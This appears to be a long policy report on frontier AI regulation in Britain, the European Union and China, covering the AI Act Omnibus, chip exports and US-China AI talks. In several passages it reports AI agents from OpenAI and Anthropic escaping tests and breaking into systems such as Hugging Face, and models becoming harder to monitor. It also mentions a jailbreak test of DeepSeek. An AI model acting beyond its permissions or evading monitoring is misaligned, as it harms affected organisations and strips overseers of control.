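Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill in September, drafted by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence. The bill defines superintelligence as a system that could seriously damage British security by displacing or evading the human authorities. The Commons scheduled its first full debate for 13 November, but Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* said the bill had little chance of passing without the government's backing.

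Ministers began to use stronger language. In his speech of 12 October, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and told developers not to release systems whose risks they could not control. He also planned to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before the Lords, to cover loss of control and the reporting of serious incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute replied in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the speech contained "no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She said the reporting duty might apply only to victims. In that case, a hospital would have to report a break-in, but the company whose AI agent broke in would not. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree how far its rules should go and which risks they should cover.

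In November a cyberattack forced the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, to take some services offline. On 30 November Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that the attack had been "enabled using AI tools", and that AI able to improve itself without human direction was bringing the world to a "dangerous tipping point". He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. He also proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human control, openness about risks, independent checks and the prevention of misuse. He hopes the G20 group of large economies will agree to it at the summit Britain hosts in November 2027.

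Burnham indicated that these international principles should come before a British AI bill, and Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) found no timetable for one. His domestic measures dealt mostly with cyber defence. They included a review of every department's defences and an amendment with a promise to consider whether the cyber bill should cover government services. The Budget had also provided £500 million. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says this covers frontier testing, cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, but doesn't give the institute's share. Burnham talked about loss of control more directly than most heads of government have, but the measures he could deliver immediately were about security.

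### Is it reasonable to wait?

The government made its main argument in September, when it rejected a Lords proposal for an emergency power to shut down a dangerous model. A spokesperson said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models at home would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere (LBC, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'*, 2026). Another argument is that the institute can change its tests whenever the models change, whereas a statute might fix a threshold that soon becomes outdated. Companies may also tell a scientific partner things they would not tell an inspector.

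The point about leverage is a good objection to a kill switch, but not to what Labour had promised. A duty to submit models for testing and report incidents doesn't depend on being able to turn AI off in other countries. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so Parliament can regulate at least one frontier developer directly. American companies could respond to a British law by keeping their newest models out of the country, and heavy duties would make that more likely. But they would have little reason to do so if the law mainly required the access they already give.

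Parliament could also keep the law flexible by letting ministers update the thresholds through regulations, which need much less parliamentary time than a new act. The concern that companies might become less candid is harder to dismiss, since a company under a legal duty may share only what the law demands. Outsiders can't tell whether that would be worse than the present arrangement, because they can't see how much companies now volunteer.

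The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, and its research director, Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way". In the letter, quoted by Self (2026) in *Burnham*, they also stressed that they were highly uncertain. If they are right, a government that waits for proof before it drafts a bill will still be taking the bill through Parliament when it needs the powers.

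Waiting for the G20 is riskier still, because the group works by consensus and includes the United States. Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, so he could hold up a British law by refusing to agree to the compact. An agreement that included both the United States and China would do more for safety than a British statute, and Burnham accepted that governments might have to introduce some safeguards before the summit. But Parliament could require two of his four principles now: prompt incident reporting and independent checks. If Burnham waits until after the summit, he will have less than two years to pass the bill before the next general election, which is due by August 2029.

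## The European Union's AI Act and its delay

Britain has promised a law on frontier AI since 2024, and the European Union passed one that year. The AI Act took effect in August 2024 and applies to any developer that offers a model in Europe, wherever the company is based. Critics soon argued that rules like these were making Europe poorer. In July 2026 the Union postponed a large part of the Act but kept the duties on frontier developers. A few days later it gained the power to enforce those duties.

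### Frontier duties and high-risk uses

The Act contains two sets of rules that are easy to confuse. One covers high-risk uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, scores borrowers or works as a safety part in a lift. The other covers general-purpose models, which can do many tasks, and applies its strictest duties to models with "systemic risk", which roughly means frontier models.

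The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A developer can argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission, the Union's executive, can also add a model below the threshold if it is capable enough, and can change the threshold without a new law. These powers partly address Newsom's complaint that California's bill would miss small but dangerous models.

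Developers of models with systemic risk have four main duties:

- evaluate the model, including with tests in which people deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce its systemic risks;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, without undue delay;
- protect the model and the computers it runs on against cyber attacks.

The Commission's list of systemic risks, quoted by Fortune (2026), includes loss of control and chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, as well as harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. The Act therefore covers AI safety in the sense used here, along with other concerns. Publishing a model's weights does not exempt a developer from these duties, whereas the White House framework excludes open models.

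A developer that breaks the rules can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission can also restrict a model or take it off the European market. But the Act generally exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and this exemption became important in the summer of 2026.

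### The dispute of 2023

The Commission's April 2021 proposal regulated uses of AI and had little to do with general-purpose models. After the release of ChatGPT, the European Parliament added duties for "foundation models", an earlier term for roughly the same models. By October 2023 negotiators were moving towards a scheme with heavier duties for the most powerful models. France, Germany and Italy then objected so firmly that Parliament's representatives walked out of a meeting on 10 November. In a joint paper that month, the three governments argued that the Act should regulate applications of AI rather than the technology itself. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", with no penalties at first.

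France and Germany each had a promising company to protect. Mistral had started in Paris that April, and Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who was an adviser to the company and a shareholder, warned that the Act could kill it. Aleph Alpha, in Heidelberg, had just announced funding of about $500 million from backers including Bosch and SAP. Italy had no developer of similar standing, so protecting national companies cannot explain the whole dispute. The three governments' argument about the AI race also differed from the American one, because Europe had no lead in frontier models to lose and they wanted to keep a chance of catching up.

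Negotiators reached a compromise on 8 December. All developers of general-purpose models would have documentation and copyright duties, but only the most powerful models would be subject to safety duties. OpenAI's GPT-4 was thought to be above the 10^25 threshold, and Mistral's models were well below it. The codes that the three governments had wanted were kept as a way for companies to show they were complying with binding law. President Macron complained a few days later that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced or invented, but all 27 governments approved the text in February 2024.

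Later that month Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million in it. The deal angered some members of Parliament, because Mistral's supporters had asked for lighter rules so that Europe could have an alternative to American companies. It suggests that governments should be careful about designing a safety law around one company's prospects. Mistral's supporters may still have been sincere, since a young company needs computing power and customers.

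### Draghi, Washington and the call for a pause

In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and former head of the European Central Bank, published a report on European competitiveness that the Commission had requested. He argued that Europe was falling behind mainly because of slow productivity growth, and that weakness in technology explained much of the gap. About 70% of foundation models since 2017 had come from the United States. The EU raised 5% of the world's venture capital, against 52% for the United States and 40% for China. Draghi also counted around 100 laws on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks across the member states. He cited the AI Act's extra duties for models above the computing threshold as an example of rules that could hold back innovation.

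The report quickly influenced policy. Politis' *Council Gives Final Approval to Simplified EU Artificial Intelligence Rules* traces the EU's drive to simplify its rules to October 2024, when national leaders asked for action on the problems that Draghi and another former Italian prime minister, Enrico Letta, had identified. In November the leaders called for a "simplification revolution". From February 2025 the Commission proposed ten packages of amendments, called omnibuses, on subjects ranging from chemicals to defence.

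On 11 February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposed AI liability directive because it saw no prospect of agreement. The 2022 proposal would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. Vice President Vance criticised European rules in Paris the same day, but the Commission must have planned the withdrawal before his speech. A revised product liability law covers software sold from 9 December 2026, but it compensates only individuals, so a company could not use it if an AI agent broke into its systems.

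In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main duties for high-risk uses and general-purpose models. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause and no grace period. In September, Draghi called for a pause in the rules on high-risk uses until their drawbacks were clearer. Two months later, the Commission proposed delaying those rules.

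The Trump administration also pressed the Union. In April 2025 it objected to a draft of the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, and in August Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. Days after the Commission proposed the delay, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Europe would have to change its digital rules if it wanted lower tariffs on steel.

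American pressure may have made a delay more likely, but the Commission's choice of what to delay fits the demands of European industry better than American ones. The Commission proposed to postpone rules affecting many European firms that make machines and medical devices, or use AI to hire people and grant loans, but not the duties for frontier AI, which fall mostly on American companies.

### The Code of Practice

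The Act describes companies' duties only briefly, so the Union invited independent experts to write a code explaining how to meet them. About a thousand people and organisations took part. The code was due in May 2025 but came out on 10 July, three weeks before the duties began to apply. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which concerns only models with systemic risk.

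A company that signs the safety chapter must decide in advance how much risk it would accept, and go ahead with a model only if the risk stays within that limit. It must normally also bring in outside evaluators. It must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model within five days and a death within ten. Much of this resembles what companies promised in Seoul, where they could also set their own limits. But under the code they have to send their reasoning to a regulator, which can ask for more information and fine them for breaking the AI Act.

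OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the code. Meta refused, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter and complained about the copyright rules. These decisions suggest that some companies found other parts of the code harder to accept than safety. Meta had accepted the Seoul commitments, so its refusal may have had more to do with the regulator or the other chapters than with safety limits. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and find its own way to show that it does.

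### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025. Under the original version, described by Mondaq, the high-risk rules would have applied only after the Commission confirmed that companies had the standards and guidance they needed. It also set latest dates by which the rules would apply regardless. Parliament preferred fixed dates and adopted its position in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

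Negotiators had hoped for a deal in late April but disagreed about products already covered by other safety laws, as Mondaq reported. They settled on 7 May. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) made the following changes to the timetable:

| Rule | Earlier date | Date after the Omnibus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duties on general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | No change |
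| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | No change |
| High-risk uses such as hiring, credit and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products such as lifts and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI for sexual images made without consent and for child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

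The official reason for the delay was that technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready. This is a fair reason, because a company told to make a system "accurate" or "robust" needs to know how to demonstrate compliance, and without a standard it has to pay lawyers and engineers to guess. But the late standards were partly the Union's own failure, and the delay will also hurt people whom a hiring system wrongly rejects.

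The delay will also have effects after 2027. In general, a private company that puts a high-risk system on the market before the rules apply can keep selling it without meeting them, unless it significantly changes the design. A developer could therefore launch a hiring system in November 2027 and sell the same version for years.

The Omnibus also weakened some rules permanently. Employers previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now only have to take steps to support their learning. The Omnibus narrowed the definition of a safety component and moved machinery to separate legislation, which is supposed to give the same level of protection. The change most relevant to frontier models, which got less attention, removed the Commission's power to give the Code of Practice general validity across the Union. Lawmakers justified the removal on the grounds that the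 code had limited legal effect.

The AI Office, however, gained more control over AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model, and over AI in very large online platforms and search engines. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* links the new ban on sexual images to the scandal over Grok, xAI's chatbot. The scandal fits Birkland's account of focusing events fairly well, because the harm was easy to see and the victims were identifiable. The summer's break-ins came too late to have a similar effect. OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face on 11 July, three days after the Omnibus was signed.

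Parliament gave its final approval on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. Szczepanski (2026), in *AI Omnibus*, points out that the result was less comfortable than it looked. The nationalist Patriots for Europe group refused to support the final compromise. Most French members of the Socialist group and of the liberal group Renew abstained, and the French Socialists had voted against the agreement in an earlier ballot. National governments adopted the law in the Council on 29 June, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original high-risk rules would have applied.

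### Does the Act hold back European AI?

The frontier duties can't have caused the gap Draghi described. His figures on models go back to 2017, eight years before the duties applied, and Europe's shortage of venture capital is older still. Aleph Alpha moved away from building its own large models in 2024, before it had any duties under the Act, and its founder said a European language model was not enough of a business. Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, a month after the duties began. Mistral might have raised more without the rules, so this one success doesn't show that they are harmless, but investors had clearly not given up on European AI.

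There is better evidence that broad digital rules can do damage. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen et al., 2022) found that after the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, about a third of the apps in Google's app store left and the number of new apps fell by half. Some of those apps may have misused personal data, so their exit may not all have been a loss. The law applied to small developers as well as large ones. The AI Act's high-risk rules could affect small firms in a similar way, but its systemic-risk duties apply to a few developers that can afford very expensive training runs.

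Europeans have also had to wait for some American AI products. In 2024 Meta withheld a new version of its Llama models that could process images, blaming unpredictable European regulation. Its dispute at the time was mainly about using Europeans' personal data for training, which data protection law governs, so postponing the AI Act would not have settled it.

Draghi's general complaint about overlapping laws therefore has some support, and so does his call to delay high-risk rules that lacked standards. The case against the frontier duties is much weaker, although companies have had little experience of enforcement so far. The duties could become more burdensome if the Commission starts ordering changes to models or delaying releases.

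### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August, in the middle of the disclosures about escaped AI agents. The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The unit has some outside help, including a panel of independent scientists, and the AI Office has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

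On 24 August the AI Office sent its first requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two kinds. The AI Office asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models in use. The larger group of requests went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and training data, which have nothing to do with preventing catastrophes. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the companies were in the United States, Europe and Asia.

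OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their models' break-ins before they told the public, officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. This is an advantage of having a regulator to report to, though the companies might have told the Commission anyway. Both later handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. By late November, the office wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the Union and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

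The Commission may not have the power to punish anyone for the break-ins, because some lawyers think the exemption for testing before release covers them. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reported that a Commission official told reporters the rules do not apply during testing but do apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the European market. This reading makes sense as policy, because an escaped model can do as much damage as a released one, but it is open to legal challenge because a developer that loses control of a model has not obviously put it on the market. The exemption would be a weaker defence for a company that was testing a model it had already released.

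Some European politicians and campaigners want the Commission to move faster. Axel Voss, a German conservative who had led Parliament's work on the liability directive, said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Uuk also reports that three organisations and two members of Parliament sent an open letter to the European Council, where national leaders meet, calling for full enforcement of the frontier rules, including fines and removal from the market if necessary. They also pointed out that the strictest duties rely on what companies report about themselves. With about 40 people in the AI Office's safety unit, the Commission could check only a small part of those reports.

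The Commission had announced no fine or restriction on a frontier model by early December. Four months is a short time for a European investigation, so this is not yet evidence of weakness. But a request for information requires very little of the Union, so it remains at the fourth step, binding duty. The Union has gone further than Washington or London in writing rules for every frontier developer, but the Commerce Department has done more to stop a particular model, without any such rules.

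The Union has enforced its other digital laws despite its fear of Washington. In late July, Fortune reported billions of euros in recent fines on large technology companies. Restricting a frontier model would be a harder decision, because European businesses would lose a tool that their competitors elsewhere could still use. By late September, Ursula von der Leyen's Commission had not decided whether to regulate AI more strictly, partly because of the economic cost if other countries did not follow. If the courts rule that the testing exemption covers escaped agents, the Commission will have to accept the gap or ask Parliament and the national governments to reopen the Act. Reopening it would give companies that want weaker rules another chance to ask for them.

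## China: safety as a state goal alongside development

European officials worry about the cost of strict AI rules if other countries don't follow, and American opponents of regulation have the same worry about China. China does regulate AI, and it requires its companies to get approval before launching a chatbot. But its binding rules mostly concern what AI systems tell the public, and it relies largely on voluntary guidance to address catastrophic risks.

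### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so translators have to choose between them. For example, the AI Safety Governance Framework comes from the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity, and the Chinese names of both the framework and the committee contain *anquan*. An official who promises *anquan* in AI may be thinking of a model that escapes human control, a foreign hacker or a chatbot that criticises the Communist Party. The promise is weak evidence of concern about AI safety unless the official names the risk.

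Official texts usually pair *anquan* (safety or security) with development. China's 2023 rules for generative AI give the two equal weight, which leaves open what should happen when they conflict.

Since 2024 China's leaders have been more specific about AI safety. In July of that year the Party's Central Committee called for a system to oversee AI *anquan*. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, described growing concern among Chinese scientists and policymakers about catastrophic risks. In April 2025 President Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Party's top leadership, that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities. He asked for systems to monitor the technology, warn of dangers early and respond to emergencies.

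### Which rules bind companies

The 2023 rules apply to generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China. A company whose service could influence public opinion must assess the service for *anquan* (safety and security) and register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator. In practice, the company tests its model, submits the results to the regulator's provincial office, and waits for officials to run their own tests and approve the launch. By March 2025, 346 services had completed the process. Neither California nor New York requires developers to get this kind of approval before launch.

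A technical standard from 2024 lists 31 risks that companies test for, in five groups covering political content, discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of personal rights and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. A model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of acceptable ones, so a company can't pass with a chatbot that refuses everything. The list includes promoting terrorism but not loss of control over AI.

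Regulators enforce these rules. In the first stage of a 2025 campaign against misuse of AI, the Cyberspace Administration said it had acted against more than 3,500 AI products. Other binding rules cover services that imitate a human companion and require companies to label AI-generated content. A December 2025 draft of the companion rules required providers to watch for emotional dependence and have a person take over when a user threatened suicide.

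| Measure | In effect or published | Binding duties on companies? | Main concern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rules for generative AI | August 2023 | Yes, with approval before launch | Content, data and users' rights |
| Labelling rules | September 2025 | Yes | Telling AI-generated content apart |
| Rules for human-like services | July 2026 | Yes | Dependence, self-harm and children |
| Cybersecurity Law amendment | January 2026 | Nothing specific to AI developers | Support for AI, with risk monitoring |
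| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | September 2025 | No | Many risks, including weapons and loss of control |
| Industry safety commitments | December 2024 | No | Testing, security and transparency |

The last two rows list the measures that deal with catastrophe. The first version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2024, warned that a future AI might copy itself, seek power and try to take control from humans. The revision a year later added a principle of preventing a loss of control that threatens human survival, and discussed models that spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Few governments have described the danger so plainly in an official document, but companies are not legally required to follow the framework.

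The amended Cybersecurity Law is binding, but its article on AI is mostly directed at the state. The article supports research, training data and computing infrastructure, and calls for better ethical rules, risk assessment and oversight. It doesn't require developers to test for any particular danger.

The industry commitments resemble those made in Seoul. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, promised to test their models for dangers, set up safety teams and protect their systems. In 2025, a state-backed laboratory in Shanghai published a more detailed framework with thresholds for severe risks, but other developers are not required to use it.

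A model can pass the political tests and still be easy to misuse. In September 2025 CAISI, the American testing centre, tested DeepSeek's R1-0528 with a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat a model's safeguards. The model complied with 94% of clearly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. CAISI's job includes promoting American AI, so an independent test would be more convincing, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

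China has also put off a general AI law. The government's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 both listed a draft, but the 2025 plan included only work on AI's "healthy development". Officials have not explained the change in detail. Specialists usually attribute it to how fast the technology is changing and to Beijing's habit of writing narrow rules first and combining them later. This approach keeps rules easy to correct, which Collingridge would have approved of, but it also lets officials put off deciding what a frontier developer must do before training a dangerous model.

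### What holds Chinese regulators back

Economic growth is the most obvious obstacle. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for more than 70% of the economy's key areas to use AI devices and agents by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. These targets give officials a reason to avoid delays. The generative AI rules also became milder between the April 2023 draft and the final version in July. The draft would have made providers guarantee that their training data was truthful, while the final version only required them to take effective measures to improve the data. It also exempted research and internal use, so developers can avoid the approval process for models they never offer to the public.

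Local governments add to the pressure because provinces and cities use subsidies and cheap computing power to compete for AI companies. Xi complained in July 2025 that officials everywhere proposed the same projects in AI, computing and electric vehicles, and asked whether every province needed them. A city that has paid to attract a developer is unlikely to want a regulator to delay that developer's next model.

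American export controls have made advanced chips scarce in China. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on shipping these chips and had never been money. A developer short of computing power has to choose between training a better model and testing the one it has, and may well skimp on testing. But scarcity also slows the largest training runs, so its overall effect on safety is hard to judge.

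The Party's concern with political control both helps and hinders AI safety. It has given China a regulator with the power and staff to examine models, and a future government could use both against severe risks. So far, though, the regulator has spent much of its effort on political content. Chinese journalists and campaigners are also less free than Western ones to expose an accident that officials want to keep quiet.

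### Sincere concern or diplomacy?

The best evidence that Chinese leaders mean what they say about AI risks comes from texts for a domestic audience. The Central Committee's decision and Xi's remarks to the Politburo instruct Chinese officials, so they are unlikely to be meant to impress foreigners. The Party also has a selfish reason to worry, since it couldn't control a system that no human can control. Senior scientists such as Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, have signed joint warnings with Western colleagues about loss of control.

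On the other reading, Beijing talks about safety to win influence abroad and weaken the case for American export controls. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 called for AI to stay under human control and objected to barriers that keep other countries from developing it. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. At a conference a year later, Xi called for a global effort and criticised the "overstretching" of national security concerns (Ng and Chan, 2026, *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*). China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at the conference, most in the Global South, according to Asia Times. China's answer to the Western safety institutes is a network of research bodies, launched in February 2025, that also works largely to represent the country abroad.

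A government can fear losing control of AI and still use that fear to argue against chip controls, much as Britain used its own safety summit to raise its standing. Chinese leaders do seem worried, but they have not yet asked developers to give up much to prevent a catastrophe. If a regulator delayed a popular model because it could help make a weapon, that would be much better evidence of a commitment to safety, but the Chinese government has not yet announced such a case.

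China's record therefore gives the race argument some support. China's approval process for AI is stricter than anything in American law, so Americans who say that China doesn't regulate AI are wrong. They have a stronger case when they say that no Chinese law would stop a developer from training a dangerous model in private. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, argues in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that enforcement is often lenient and may give Chinese firms a short-term advantage. This is a reason to doubt that Beijing would match a burdensome American rule, but a poor reason to reject the duties to publish safety plans and report incidents, which burden developers little by comparison.

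### Selling chips to a rival

The argument can also be checked against Washington's policy on chip exports. In December 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China its H200 chip, which is about six times as powerful as the best chip the company could previously sell there. The government would take 25% of the revenue. In January 2026, the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would deny licences for such sales and began reviewing them case by case. In May, Trump refused to sign a voluntary testing order because he feared losing America's lead over China.

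On 19 November, the chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released licensing records for chip exports to China. Companies had asked to send 3.4 million chips between December and May, and the department had approved about 879,000, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. These were H200s and a similar AMD chip. Tencent could buy 150,000 and Alibaba 75,000, though the Pentagon lists both as Chinese military companies. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, doubted that the department had done "any serious national security review", according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*.

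By a rough calculation, Tencent's 150,000 chips could together perform 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law, in about 19 days. This assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of an H200's rated speed, for a total of 6 × 10^19 a second. A real training run would take longer because linking so many chips is difficult, but the sales could still have helped a Chinese rival far more than a 30-day wait before an American release.

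Few of the chips reached China. A Commerce official told the committee in July that shipments had begun but were very small, and Nvidia has since stopped them. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on a "paucity of orders" from Chinese companies, which he said were trying to build up their own chip industry. The sales therefore did little to reduce the American lead, but the administration had approved them without knowing that Chinese companies would order so few chips.

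Supporters of selling Nvidia chips to China argue that Chinese developers who depend on Nvidia will buy less from Huawei and other domestic chipmakers, and that the United States keeps its best chips for itself. This policy is coherent if AI is a contest for markets, in which selling to a rival can help a country win. But many who invoke an AI race believe that the first country to build very powerful AI will gain a decisive advantage. If they are right, selling computing power to China puts the American lead at risk. An administration that accepts this risk for the sake of trade can hardly claim that any delay for safety is too dangerous.

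The inconsistency weakens the administration's position more than it weakens the argument. A member of Congress who wants to stop chip sales and also opposes safety rules is at least consistent. Tighter chip controls could even make safety rules easier to accept, because a country with a longer lead can use more of that time for testing.

Washington moved in that direction in November, during a scandal over Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's relationship with a woman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. A rule announced on 16 November restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres and required a licence when they had foreign manufacturers make such chips for them. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI cancelled a $150 million contract to rent Nvidia chips. But Bessent did not expect policy on Nvidia's exports to change, according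 to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

Congress may go further through the annual defence bill. Lau and colleagues report that members circulated provisions from four chip bills, including an updated AI OVERWATCH Act, which would permanently bar Chinese buyers from purchasing the most advanced chips or using them remotely. House Speaker Mike Johnson and Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries both support adding chip restrictions. Johnson, who opposes a moratorium on AI development, is therefore willing to limit an American company's sales to stay ahead of China. These provisions would serve AI security but wouldn't require American developers to do any testing.

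### The dialogue with Washington

During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, China and the United States agreed in principle to hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who lead the two countries' trade negotiations, held the first session in September, shortly before Xi's visit to the White House.

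The two governments' statements after that visit were almost identical. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both as planning to exchange views on risks and benefits, meet again by or in November, and set up a channel for incidents. But the White House wrote "super intelligence" throughout, where Beijing wrote "AI". The White House fact sheet, reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), said both leaders had agreed to use the American term. A Chinese spokesperson said only that China respected it, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM comments on US' use of 'superintelligence' instead of 'artificial intelligence'*. The difference in wording is trivial in itself, but within a day the two governments had given different accounts of what they had agreed.

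The two governments' aims differ more than their statements do. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Bessent has mentioned uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups as possible topics. The Chinese Foreign Ministry used the occasion to ask for a central United Nations role in governing AI. In October Foreign Minister Wang Yi proposed discussing "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). The Trump administration has shown no interest in such rules.

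On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. *美財長：中美已就AI設立新對話機制，防範共同風險及避免誤解* (2026), from the Hong Kong outlet etnet, adds that he warned in the same speech against illusions about the two countries' differences. Nine days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved. China's account, as reported in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), was vaguer, saying that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. In 2024 Xi and President Biden had already agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

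The Taiwanese report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (UDN) gave 27 November as the date of the next round of US-China AI talks, but it is unclear whether the meeting took place. Ten days before that date, the two governments still had not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

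A channel also works only if someone reports the incident. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first have to make their major AI companies report serious incidents at home, then agree on which ones to pass on. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report significant cyber incidents within hours, but that rule wasn't written for a developer whose model misbehaves on someone else's network. The United States has no general federal requirement of this kind. OpenAI took more than a week to connect its agents with the Hugging Face break-in, so no hotline could have warned Beijing before then.

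A crisis hotline also depends on both sides answering. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the US military shot down a Chinese balloon. A government may be just as reluctant to admit that it has lost control of an AI system, since the admission would reveal a weakness and perhaps a capability.

Even a working channel would not show either government whether the other was secretly training dangerous models, so it couldn't verify an agreement to slow down. The exchange on testing looks more promising. In the two-country game, a government's choice depends on how large it thinks the risk is, and shared test methods could lead both governments to conclude that it is large. Sharing methods might do this without revealing how capable each country's best models are. In Armstrong and colleagues' analysis, revealing that information can sometimes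 make a race more dangerous.

In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Abiri suggests that the Chinese and American governments discuss what developers must do before they release a system. China already reviews models before release and the United States invites companies to submit theirs, so both could add a few common tests for weapons and loss-of-control risks without creating a new agency. They would still have to trust each other's results, and American law would have to make the tests compulsory if Beijing wanted a firm commitment.

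The talks also depend on trade. Bessent and He set up the dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, and the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. A new dispute over tariffs or chips could interrupt the talks on AI risk, even if neither government had changed its view of the risk.

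## Canada, South Korea and Australia

Canada, South Korea and Australia all have AI companies, but none is competing with the United States and China to build the most capable models. If that competition were the main obstacle to safety regulation, these three countries should find it easier to regulate. They have acknowledged the danger by endorsing the Bletchley declaration and the Seoul ministers' statement on severe risks, and each has an AI safety institute. Yet by early December 2026 only South Korea had a law with duties for frontier developers, and when it took effect, the government thought those duties applied to no existing model.

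### Canada's lapsed act

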